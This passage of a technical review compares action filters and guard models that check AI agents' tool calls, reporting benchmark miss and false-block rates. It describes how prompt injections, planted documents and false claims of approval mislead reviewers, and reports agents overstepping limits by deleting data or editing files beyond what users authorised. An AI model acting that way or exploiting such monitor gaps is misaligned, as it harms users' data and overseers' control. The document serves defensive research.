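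Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This probably overstates the improvement slightly, because Anthropic had worked from the shared attacks. The result on unseen attacks is better evidence that the extra facts helped. All of these attacks were deliberate, so the trial shows little about overeager actions, on which the classifier did worst in March.

### Codex Auto-review

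OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex runs inside a sandbox that lets it read files, edit the project folder and run local commands, and it needs approval for anything else. With Auto-review on, a second agent reviews those requests instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox's limits, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer method four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

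Reviewing only these requests keeps the number of reviews small but leaves actions inside the sandbox unreviewed. A command that destroys work in the project folder may need no approval, whereas auto mode's classifier would review it. However, the sandbox enforces its limits even when a model misjudges a command, and auto mode does not require a sandbox.

OpenAI also gives its reviewer more to read than Anthropic gives its classifier. According to *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. It can therefore tell whether a job's identifier came from a real listing, which Anthropic's classifier cannot. But planted text and the agent's own explanations can also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues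 report that human and automated testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, but do not say whether the extra material was the cause.

After a denial, Codex receives the reviewer's reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route. It stops the current turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. The ten-in-50 limit suits long sessions better than auto mode's total of 20, because scattered false blocks do not add up over thousands of actions. A user can override a denial for one exact action, but the reviewer checks that action again and can still refuse if the policy does not let users authorise it.

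OpenAI tested the launch version of its reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning. It approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved in a sample of the company's internal work from March. That implies a false-block rate of 0.9% if every user was right, and lower if some approved risky requests without much thought. On synthetic cases, it missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections aimed at running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When the injection test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. OpenAI says most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

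Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but these rates are not directly comparable because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. OpenAI also does not state how many cases it used, so nobody can calculate a confidence interval for its result. OpenAI's figures are also out of date, since it released a new version of Auto-review around the beginning of August.

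### Judging actions on a desktop

Some agents operate a computer through its screen, with clicks and keystrokes. The position of a click reveals little about what it will do, so an action classifier for such an agent needs the screen's contents. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it therefore cannot exclude everything the agent has read. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan gave each classifier a screenshot and a text description of the interface. Of the 324 actions, 80 were labelled as allowed, 116 as unrelated to the task but harmless, and 128 as unsafe.

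The researchers compared their own prompt-based classifier with DeAction, running both on Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeAction had reached 84% accuracy when its developers tested it on a different benchmark, but its accuracy on *OSGuard* was 58%. There it labelled only 21% of the unsafe actions as unsafe, compared with 48% for the simpler prompt.

These two percentages are recall, the share of unsafe actions that the classifier labelled correctly. The system also blocks any action that the classifier labels unrelated, so the miss rates could be lower than 79% and 52%. The paper doesn't report how many unsafe actions the system allowed, but its other figures are enough to calculate a range.

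| Action classifier | Unsafe actions labelled unsafe | Unsafe actions allowed (calculated) | Allowed actions blocked (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% | 20–24% | 10% |
| Prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 1–15% | 30% |
| Prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 70% | 12–14% | 4% |

DeAction stopped most of the unsafe actions, but usually labelled them irrelevant rather than dangerous. The prompted Claude model let fewer unsafe actions through, but it also blocked nearly a third of the appropriate steps, which would make an agent hard to use. Gemini had the best balance between blocking unsafe actions and allowing appropriate ones. Mislabelling a blocked action still matters because the classifier sends its reason back to the agent. An agent told that a step is irrelevant may not learn that the step would have caused damage.

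Gemini's advantage on single actions made little difference on whole tasks, where the classifier prevented only two of the 17 unsafe completions. It turned one unsafe run into a safe success and stopped another after the agent had used up its two retries, but it also stopped a run that would have succeeded safely. In most of the unsafe runs, the agent made the same kind of mistake with the classifier as without it.

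## Why filters let unsafe actions through

A filter can miss an unsafe action because the action never reaches it, it misjudges what the user agreed to, the text doesn't reveal the harm, or the filter was built to detect a different kind of harm. A miss rate counts all of these together, but they need different remedies. For example, a better classifier still won't catch an action that skips review.

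### Actions that never reach the filter

Most filters leave some actions unreviewed to save time. Auto mode lets most edits inside the project folder run without review, Codex's reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, and a policy check covers only the tools it was written for. Each exemption rests on the assumption that the unreviewed actions won't cause serious harm. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*.

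Their benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests for routine maintenance: deleting old git branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services, and removing old files from cloud storage. The user's aim is clear in each, but the exact targets often are not. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster where other users have jobs with similar names. The researchers varied how explicit the request was, how many items it could cover, and whether it concerned a low-stakes or a high-stakes system. An answer key lists what the agent may change. In April 2026, they ran Claude Code in auto mode with Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, in isolated containers with simulated command-line tools. Claude Opus then checked every action that changed something against the answer key.

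| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Miss rate | Safe actions blocked | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 | 0% |

When the agent could not find the command-line tool it expected, it typically edited the files in the project folder that recorded the state of the jobs and the storage. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the nearest available tool, not trying to evade the filter.

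In the test, those files stood for the real system, so an edit counted as a deletion. On most real clusters, changing a local record would not cancel anyone's job. The result is more relevant to projects with files that control live systems, such as infrastructure settings that another program applies automatically. Users can review edits through version control, but changes to these files may take effect before anyone looks.

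Ji and colleagues call this gap their most consequential finding, but it accounts for only 51 of the 115 misses. If the classifier had reviewed the edits with the same error rates as on other actions, it would have caught about 15 of the 51 unsafe edits and blocked about 13 of the 42 safe ones. The overall miss rate would have fallen only from 81.0% to 70.3%.

Even a 70.3% miss rate is far above the 17% that Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic's figure describes the classifier's two passes, so edits that skip both passes cannot explain the difference. Much of it comes from the deliberate ambiguity of the cases Ji and colleagues used, which placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and gave them similar names. Anthropic collected actions that had gone wrong in ordinary sessions. The false-block rate in the tests by Ji and colleagues was also much higher than Anthropic's 0.4%,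 as one would expect if both safe and unsafe actions were harder to classify. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two miss rates directly or applying theirs to everyday use.

The labels also differ, since Anthropic's came from people's objections to real actions, while AmPermBench relies on its answer key and a model judge. The key is strict in places. For example, the broadest job requests refer to "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets and drop the word "my", but the key still counts only the user's own jobs as authorised. A classifier that took such a request literally would allow actions that the key counts as unsafe.

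A human annotator checked 50 of the judge's labels and agreed with 44. All six disagreements concerned file edits, so the labels behind the 70.3% are probably more reliable than those behind the 81.0%. Ji and colleagues found that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%. But if the judge and the annotator disagreed at the same 12% rate across all 253 actions, about 30 labels would be in doubt. Cloud storage cleanup tasks also accounted for 84 of the 142 unsafe actions, and without them the miss rate would be 64%.

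Auto mode made little difference to how often the agent finished whole tasks safely. It did so in 29.7% of tasks with permission checks off and 32.8% with auto mode on. The gap is about four tasks and could be due to chance, because the researchers ran each task only once.

Deciding which edits skip review based on what the file controls, as well as where it is stored, would fix this kind of miss. Claude Code already does this for its protected paths, and a user could write a hook that checks edits to other sensitive files. The exemptions exist because more review takes time and causes more false blocks. Codex's narrower review leaves a larger gap of this kind. Wu and colleagues left Codex's reviewer out of a comparison of filters because most of the harms in their benchmarks would occur inside its default sandbox, where the reviewer would not check them.

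### Consent that the filter misreads

The classifier did review the other 64 actions that auto mode wrongly allowed on AmPermBench. One likely reason it allowed them is that it misread the user's consent, as it did in most of the misses that Anthropic examined. In this kind of error, the classifier correctly finds that a soft block rule applies ($S$ in the formula for auto mode's rules) but is wrong about whether the user asked for this exact action ($U$).

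Anthropic describes two ways the classifier lets unsafe actions through. It may take a general request to cover a drastic step the user never mentioned, as in the "clean up the PR" case. It may also treat the user's approval of one action as permission for later ones like it. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It does not say what the drawbacks were. The most likely one is extra false blocks, because people often authorise actions loosely and a stricter test of consent would also stop work they wanted.

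On AmPermBench, the classifier could hardly distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Of the actions it reviewed, it blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones. Blocking three in ten at random would have worked about as well. The comparison is not exact, because the agent sometimes retried blocked commands one target at a time, which inflated the number of false blocks. But the two rates together are better evidence than the miss rate alone that the classifier had trouble judging whether an action was authorised, since a filter that was merely too lenient would have blocked few safe actions.

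The classifier seems to have responded to how dangerous an action looked. Across all actions, including edits the classifier never reviewed, auto mode blocked 12% of unsafe actions on low-stakes systems and 25% on high-stakes ones. For safe actions, the share blocked rose from 9% to 35%. Higher stakes therefore made the classifier block more actions without making it better at recognising what the user had authorised.

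Ji and colleagues also suggest that the classifier misses precise operations more often than broad ones. The miss rate was 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered the widest range. This evidence is weaker because the confidence intervals for those two rates overlap (83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%), although Ji and colleagues state that they do not. The trend is also weaker and less regular within individual types of task.

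Filters let unsafe actions through partly because they lack information. Whether the user consented to cancelling a particular job may depend on who owns it, and the classifier has no access to the listing that names the owner. Giving the classifier this information would help, as would a policy check that looks up the owner.

Ray removed this complication by testing whether judges notice who gave an instruction. He built 123 pairs in which the proposed action and all the text were identical. In one member of each pair, the instruction to take the action came from the user. In the other, it came from a tool's output, which had no authority. A judge that took account of authority should rate the second as riskier. The results for three small models running on a local machine were:

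| Judge's size (parameters) | Unauthorised action rated riskier | Same rating | Authorised action rated riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 123 | 0 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 |

The smallest model's ratings did not depend on the source of the instruction, and the middle one's barely did. In Ray's full agent runs, a judge of that middle size had stopped most attacks only by blocking most tool calls. This test suggests that it blocked so many because it could rarely use the user's authority to decide which to allow. The largest model almost always ranked the pair correctly, but it might still fail to block one and allow the other, because both ratings could fall on the same side of the threshold.

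*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) also varies authority while keeping the operation fixed, placing each of 50 scenarios in four authorisation contexts. On one set of 24 linked pairs, the lowest-scoring model judged both members correctly in four pairs and the highest-scoring model in 23. Models therefore differ greatly in how sensitive they are to permission, and a developer would need to test a particular judge for this before relying on it.

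Even a judge that looks for permission may accept a false claim of it. In another of Ray's tests, 11 judges scored 35 instructions from attackers, first as written and then with a short, false statement that somebody had approved them. At a fixed threshold, the false statement raised the miss rate of eight judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. The other three showed no clear change, though two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed slightly fewer instructions when the false statement was added. The judges saw only the instructions and had no conversation to check the claim against, so a filter with access to the user's messages might do better. But the result supports Anthropic's decision not to show its classifier the agent's own explanations.

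Auto mode's verdicts depend heavily on where a request appears. *Ajar* (2026) had an agent running Sonnet 5 propose particular tool calls and recorded whether auto mode allowed them. Auto mode denied some calls, but it allowed every call when the request was in the user's message. This is largely intended, because a user can authorise most actions. It also means that the filter is only as reliable as the separation between the user's messages and other text, which is why Anthropic has an extra review of tasks that one agent hands to another.

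Ji and colleagues propose that a filter ask the user to confirm high-risk actions that may be authorised, which auto mode now refuses. The user usually knows whether an action was authorised, so asking would settle many cases that a classifier cannot decide reliably. But confirmation works only when somebody is present, and users who approve 97% of prompts may approve these too. Confirmation would be more useful if the prompts were rare and named the exact items at risk.

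### Harm that the text does not show

A filter may correctly interpret what the user wants and still fail to predict what a command will do. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile the project, and the agent proposes the standard build command. That command runs whatever clean-up steps the project's build file lists. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the same request and command delete only the build folder in one workspace but also delete the source code and the repository's history in another, because the two build files differ.

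No amount of care can separate two cases that look identical to the filter. If a filter receives the same input for a dangerous action and a safe one, it must block both equally often. In terms of its miss rate $m$ and false-block rate $f$ on such pairs,

$$m = 1 - f$$

A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false-block rate by the same number of percentage points. The filter needs more information to improve on this trade-off.

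Wu and colleagues' system, CAPER, gets that information by running the command before deciding whether to approve it. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works. It then runs the command there with the network switched off, records what the command does, and withholds the output from the agent. It turns this record into a short report of lasting file changes, attempted network connections, reads of password files and similar effects. A separate model receives the report along with the user's task, the conversation and the command. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes and releases the output, so the command runs only once. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

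In one test task, the user asks for a database migration, and the project's migration command also drops three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and its approver blocked the change. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part of the migration that the user needed.

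The researchers tested CAPER on two benchmarks. They used 682 tasks from SABER in which naively carrying out a legitimate request would cause harm. In some, planted instructions mislead the agent; in others, the agent may make a mistake, or the state of the workspace makes the user's explicit request dangerous. They also built YoloFS-Ext, which has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each of these tasks has a matching version in which the tool is harmless. Every system in the table used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent.

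| System | How it works | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Runs every command | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | Rules, with a model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | Guard model for tool calls | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Guard model that applies a written policy | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
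| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Content-safety model | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | Shows the agent its file changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | Rules and a substitute classifier | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | Judges observed effects | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | Judges observed effects | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The filters that read only text came close to the formula's prediction. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmful commands and 3.9% of the matching safe ones, and TS-Guard blocked 8.8% of each. CAPER blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the safe ones.

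TS-Guard's 94.1% is worse than the result with no filter, even though it blocked 39% of the commands it received in these tasks. This may be because it stopped the agent from inspecting tools before running them, but the paper does not test this explanation.

A filter could also try to read the invoked code and predict its effects. When Wu and colleagues gave CAPER's approver such predictions instead of observations, harm fell to 3.9%, lower than CAPER's own figure. But the approver also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, including every twin whose tool was a compiled program that the predicting model could not read. Observation therefore helped most by showing which commands were safe.

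A filter can see an action's effects and still misjudge them. With a weaker approver, adding the observed effects reduced blocks on safe twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. CAPER's usual approver was more lenient when it saw the full conversation. Only 1.0% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm when it received just the command and the observed effects, compared with 7.8% when it also received the conversation. It may have found reasons in the conversation to excuse damage that was clear from the observed effects, much as auto mode's classifier infers consent that the user never gave. No user in YoloFS-Ext had asked for the files to be deleted, but a general-purpose filter still needs the conversation because another user might have.

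The results for YoloFS show why the decision has to come before changes become permanent. YoloFS tells the agent what changed and lets the agent undo it. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those tasks ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. On SABER, YoloFS did no better than running without approval, partly because the agent cannot take back a password after sending it.

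#### How far the comparison goes

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode using the official Claude Code program with its own rules and classifier prompt, but with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier model, so they did not test the product as Anthropic ships it. Anthropic's own model might have done better on SABER, where some of the harms are visible in the text. It would have had less room to improve on YoloFS-Ext, because the classifier's input usually does not show what the tool does.

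CAPER's approver used the same OpenAI model as the classifier, so the comparison inside Claude Code is fairly even. Replacing the classifier with CAPER cut harmful outcomes by about a third on SABER and by almost nine-tenths on YoloFS-Ext. But CAPER's approver also had a different prompt and could read tool results, so observation may not account for the whole difference.

All the harms in YoloFS-Ext are changes to local files, which suits CAPER well. SABER covers more kinds of harm, and CAPER's gain there was smaller. The researchers also revised SABER's scoring, but CAPER still did best under the original scoring, with 9.0% harmful outcomes against at least 16.0% for the other six systems.

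Some of the gain on SABER came with a drop in finished work. The agent safely completed 57.4% of tasks with no approval step and 48.6% with CAPER, while the share it declined or paused rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. SABER has no safe twins, so its results do not show how many of CAPER's blocks were mistaken. The 1.0% for YoloFS-Ext counts only blocks on the command that does the requested work. CAPER blocked at least one command in about 107 of the 204 YoloFS-Ext tasks, so at least five twins must have had a command blocked.

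CAPER also costs more to run. On SABER, the model calls cost about 1.9 US cents per task, compared with 0.6 cents for the agent alone. Most of the expense comes from using a capable model as the approver, since the same approver without the effects report cost 1.7 cents per task. The approver typically took 3.2 seconds per decision, and the snapshot and tracing added about half a second to each allowed command.

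#### Effects that rollback cannot undo

Restoring a snapshot reverses only the changes made inside the container. If a trial run could reach the internet, it might send a file, charge a card or delete a remote database before the approver saw anything. CAPER therefore disables the network, but then the trial run cannot show what a remote service would do.

The PocketOS deletion is an example of this gap. A trial run would have shown an attempt to contact Railway, but not that the request deleted the production volume and its backups, because those changes took place on Railway's servers. The approver might still have blocked the request because of its wording or the stray token, but it would have been judging text again. For remote services, Wu and colleagues suggest a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. This would give the approver the content of the request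 but not its consequences. A remote service could reveal the consequences itself if it offered a preview or a delay, as Railway now does for deletions.

A program may also behave differently after its trial run if its behaviour depends on the time, chance or its surroundings, and an attacker could exploit that. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER. The system also covers only shell commands. If the agent adds harmful code to a file, CAPER can catch it when a later command runs that code. But it does not review an edit that does damage by itself, so the gap that Ji and colleagues found would remain.

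### Filters built for another kind of harm

Some filters receive the right information and still miss the harm because their developers trained them to detect something else. Meta built Llama Guard 3, for example, to detect unsafe content such as instructions for violence. An unsafe tool call may contain no such content, as when an agent sends a payment to the wrong account and the call includes only an ordinary name and number.

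Ray tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on two datasets. The first was 60 tool calls that he labelled himself, including destructive actions, injected instructions and breaches of four policies, such as a limit on payments. The second was the set of AgentDojo instructions he had used to compare judge models. The 35 unsafe items in that set are attackers' goals.

| Test set | Miss rate | False-block rate |
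|---|---|---|
| Ray's own tool calls | 15% | 9% |
| AgentDojo instructions | 46% | 10% |

The false-block rates are nearly the same, so a change in overall strictness cannot explain why the filter missed three times as large a share on AgentDojo. Ray concludes that a list of harmful kinds of content transfers only partly to the policies an agent must follow, and that calling a model a guardrail does not guarantee that it will perform well on a new task.

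These results could also have other explanations. The filter missed 16 of 35 instructions, a rate of 46% with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 62%, and the first set is also small. AgentDojo was harder for general-purpose models too. The AUC of Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that Ray prompted to rate policy violations, fell from 0.98 on his own set to about 0.81 on AgentDojo. Some attackers' goals in AgentDojo read like ordinary requests and are unsafe only because of who made them, and the filter had no information about who that was. Part of the 46% is therefore due to missing information, as with the hidden harms in YoloFS-Ext.

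The mismatch probably still matters, because Ray reports that general-purpose judges could do better than Llama Guard on the AgentDojo instructions. Qwen3Guard's results in Wu and colleagues' test are also consistent with this. Qwen3Guard applies a fixed list of content harms, and it blocked no commands on YoloFS-Ext. But nothing in those commands revealed the damage, so a filter designed for agents might have allowed them too.

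Designing a filter for agents does not guarantee good results either. DeAction, the classifier for desktop agents, did much worse on *OSGuard* than on its developers' own benchmark. Wu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy suited to the task, the same one that CAPER's approver used. Harm on SABER was 18.6% with gpt-oss-safeguard and 16.0% with Qwen3Guard, a difference that chance could explain.

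How well general-purpose judges detect unsafe actions also depends on the kind of harm. Qwen2.5-3B had an AUC of 0.92 on Ray's own tool calls, 0.86 on injected instructions in another benchmark, InjecAgent, and 0.69 on AgentHarm, where the user's own request is harmful. A developer who chose it for the 0.92 would get worse results if the agent mostly faced harmful user requests.

A developer therefore has to measure a filter on the actions their own agent might take and the policies that apply to it. Ray advises setting the threshold with examples of the violations that matter in that system. This takes more examples than most developers have. When he aimed for a miss rate of 5% with the AgentDojo instructions, all 23 of his judges ended up with thresholds that blocked everything, because half of the 35 unsafe instructions was too small a sample to support a less restrictive threshold.

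## Instructions and filters compared on the same tasks

Comparing a violation rate from one benchmark with a miss rate from another does little to help a developer choose between an instruction and a filter, because the agents, tasks and definitions of harm all differ. Four studies from 2026 kept the agent and tasks fixed and changed only the defence. They seem to disagree about how effective instructions are.

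In *AgentPolicyForge*'s test, PolicyGym, simulated users asked Claude Sonnet 5 to do things that broke a company's policy. The developers either put the policy in the agent's prompt or gave it to a separate guard model that checked the agent's calls. In *AIRGuard*, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) added a policy to the agent's prompt, then built a program to enforce the same policy. They compared the two on DTAP-150, a set of 100 attacks and 50 ordinary tasks.

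*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven existing defences on AgentDyn, a prompt-injection benchmark with 60 ordinary tasks and 560 attacks, and retested several of them on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers a wider range of risks. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared general safety advice in the system prompt with three checks on tool calls. Its benchmark, GABench, has 580 tasks such as managing a calendar or answering a customer.

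In the table, an unsafe outcome is an attack or forbidden request that ended in the forbidden action, except on Agent-SafetyBench, where it is any response that a judge model rated unsafe.

| Test and agent model | Defence | Unsafe outcomes | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGym, Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 98.5% | No requests refused |
| PolicyGym, Claude Sonnet 5 | Policy in the prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% of requests refused |
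| PolicyGym, Claude Sonnet 5 | Trained guard | 8.2% | 7.5% of requests blocked |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | None | 22% | 86% of tasks completed |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | Policy in the prompt | 17% | 86% of tasks completed |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | Policy enforced by a program | 4% | 75% of tasks completed |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | None | 50.4% | 45% of tasks completed |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | User's request repeated | 31.6% | 42% of tasks completed |
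| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | Tool filter | 4.6% | 5% of tasks completed |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | ActGuard | 2.5% | 43% of tasks completed |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None | 32.1% | 68% of tasks completed |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | User's request repeated | 17.3% | 70% of tasks completed |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Tool filter | 0% | 2% of tasks completed |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | ActGuard | 0% | 10% of tasks completed |
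| Agent-SafetyBench, Qwen2.5-7B | None | 82.6% | 55% of answers helpful |
| Agent-SafetyBench, Qwen2.5-7B | Safety advice | 81.0% | 50% of answers helpful |
| Agent-SafetyBench, Qwen2.5-7B | User's request repeated | 80.2% | 42% of answers helpful |
| Agent-SafetyBench, Qwen2.5-7B | Tool filter | 77.5% | 49% of answers helpful |
| GABench, six models | Safety advice | Not measured | Correct tasks: −0.3 to +5.5 points |
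| GABench, six models | Checks on tool calls | Not measured | Correct tasks: +2.8 to +7.7 points |

Before the agent starts work, the tool filter picks the tools that the user's request seems to need and makes the rest unavailable. It does not judge actions, so it is not an action filter like ActGuard.

Most of the disagreement comes from what each instruction added to the agent's context. A company policy gives the agent a rule it could not have known. Advice to be careful, or to distrust planted text, mostly repeats what the model learned in training. During an attack, the agent also reads text that somebody wrote to counteract that advice.

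### A rule the agent had not read

The way the developers built PolicyGym almost guaranteed the 98.5% figure. One model wrote a request designed to break a particular rule, such as a $500 limit on transfers. Claude Sonnet 5 then carried out the request without seeing the policy, and the developers kept the case if the call ran and broke the rule. An agent that hasn't been told about a limit has no reason to refuse a larger transfer. Every violation also used a tool that the policy allows, so the choice of tool didn't reveal the violation.

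With the policy in its prompt, the agent went ahead in 79 of the 535 threat episodes, compared with 527 without it. No other instruction in the four studies had nearly as large an effect. This situation is common because many company rules are arbitrary and a model cannot work them out for itself.

The guard, Alibaba's fairly small language model Qwen3-14B, relied on the same information. It read the policy text together with the user's request, the proposed call and the visible state of the system. The test therefore compares two models that had read the same rule, though the agent had a task to finish and the guard only had to judge the proposed call. The guard let a violation through in 44 episodes, 35 fewer than the instructed agent, and a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

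The guard's position outside the agent does not explain the gap either, because four of six guard models without this training did worse than the instructed agent when the developers gave them the same calls. The instructed agent missed violations in 14.8% of threat episodes, compared with 15.0% for Phi-4, 16.6% for GPT-6-luna, 19.6% for the untrained Qwen3-14B and 32.5% for PolicyGuard-4B, which its own developers had trained to detect policy violations. Claude Haiku 4.5 (10.5%) and Cloudflare's Clef-Flash (13.5%) did better. Phi-4 also blocked 28.4% of the acceptable requests, more than three times the share the instructed agent refused. A developer who installs a guard without testing it may therefore get worse results than from a few lines in the system prompt.

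Much of the improvement from training came from making the guard more decisive. The guard rates each call on a five-level scale, and only the top level blocks the call. Before training, it often rated a violating call as something to verify, which let the call run. If every such rating counts as a block, the untrained guard misses 3.2% of threat episodes and the trained one 3.0%, a difference of one episode. The untrained guard then blocks 14.6% of acceptable requests and the trained one 12.5%. A developer could therefore have removed most of the untrained guard's misses by lowering the threshold, but this would have caused about twice as many false blocks as the trained guard makes at the usual threshold (7.5%).

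The size of the guard's lead also depends on who labelled its training data. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote those labels and proposed the test labels, which a person then reviewed. When the developers retrained the guard with labels from a program that checks the rules, it missed 11.4%, compared with 14.8% for the instructed agent, a difference that could be due to chance. The two training runs also used different examples, so the labels may not be the only reason the lead changed.

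The developers also tested both defences on groups of scenarios that they had left out of training. The instructed agent committed violations in 13.2% of these threat episodes and refused 9.2% of acceptable requests. The guard missed 7.9% of the threat episodes and blocked 5.9% of acceptable requests. The difference between 20 violations and 12 in 152 threat episodes could be due to chance. These "out-of-domain" scenarios still used the same ten kinds of policy as the training scenarios, filled in from the same templates.

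The guard blocked far too much on data less like its training data. In 180 cases with simulated tool responses, it missed 2.2% of the violations but blocked 47.8% of the acceptable calls. On recorded runs from VIOLA, a benchmark for multi-agent systems, it missed 18.8% of the runs with a violation and wrongly flagged 12 of the 18 acceptable ones. Those runs averaged about 15 calls each, and one false alarm flagged the whole run. The developers did not test the instructed agent on either set, so the results don't show whether an instruction would have done better.

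### An attack in the same context

The central principle of the policy that Qin and colleagues tested is that material the agent reads may inform its work, but only the user's task or a trusted policy can authorise an action. In the prompt version, the agent was given this policy and asked to report its decisions, but there was no enforcement. Successful attacks fell from 22 to 17 out of 100, a drop that chance could explain.

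Only four attacks succeeded against the enforced version. For each proposed call, this version identifies the kind of action, its target, its likely effect and the material that prompted it. It then checks whether the task authorises that action on that target. For sensitive actions it also estimates the risk, which can lead to a stricter decision but can never authorise something the task did not. It also records earlier steps so that it can catch a sequence such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside address.

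An agent that has been told to distrust documents can still fail to apply that instruction. In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, a planted document describes an outside web address as an "audit" endpoint. The agent may conclude that sending the report there is part of the job because the document presents it that way. The program checks only whether the user's task covers sending data to that address, so the document's description doesn't affect the result.

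The AgentDyn results show the same weakness more clearly, because the test is larger. Spotlighting, one of the defences tested, marks every tool result as untrusted and tells the agent not to follow instructions inside it. It reduced successful attacks only from 282 to 263 out of 560 with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, and from 180 to 159 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Repeating the user's original request after each tool result worked much better, reducing them to 177 and 97, though nearly a third of attacks on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded. The repeated request contains no warning, but it puts the user's goal after the planted text, so the agent reads it last. This fits Gamage's finding that putting a rule back into a long context restores compliance, and it suggests that the position of a text can matter more than what it forbids.

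The tool filter's low attack rates are misleading because the filter left the agents able to do very little, whether for the user or for an attacker. With the filter on, GPT-4o-mini completed 3 of 60 ordinary tasks and Qwen3.5 completed one. Tasks in AgentDyn often depend on information that the agent finds along the way, so the tools it will need cannot be predicted from the user's first request.

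ActGuard worked well with GPT-4o-mini. Only 14 of 560 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 26 ordinary tasks, compared with 27 without a defence. When an attack was present, however, the agent finished the user's task in 147 episodes instead of 202. With Qwen3.5, the number of ordinary tasks completed fell from 41 to 6. Wang and colleagues do not explain this drop, but it means that how much a filter reduces task completion with one agent is a poor guide to how much it will do so with another.

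Some of these figures may reflect faulty reproductions, because Wang and colleagues set up the rival defences themselves to compare them with their own. At least one result looks wrong. Progent raised successful attacks on Qwen3.5 from 180 to 510, which should not happen with a defence that only restricts an agent to the tools and actions its task requires. The results for the repeated request, spotlighting and the tool filter are less doubtful because those defences come with AgentDyn.

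Wang and colleagues used an automated search to find their own defence. One model diagnosed failures in the program that runs the agent, another rewrote the program, and the search built on versions that kept the agent useful enough. With GPT-4o-mini, the selected version completed 28 of the 60 ordinary tasks and let 17 of 560 attacks succeed. These figures are probably optimistic because the search used the same benchmark to choose among versions. A version can also combine prompts, planning steps and checks on actions, so the results do not show which of them made it effective.

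### Advice the agent mostly follows already

General safety advice, which names no particular rule, made little difference wherever researchers tested it. On Agent-SafetyBench, Wang and colleagues used the benchmark's own advice, which tells the agent to gather the information it needs, respect known constraints, avoid unsafe tools, and check its parameters and results. Unsafe responses fell by less than two percentage points and helpful answers by about five.

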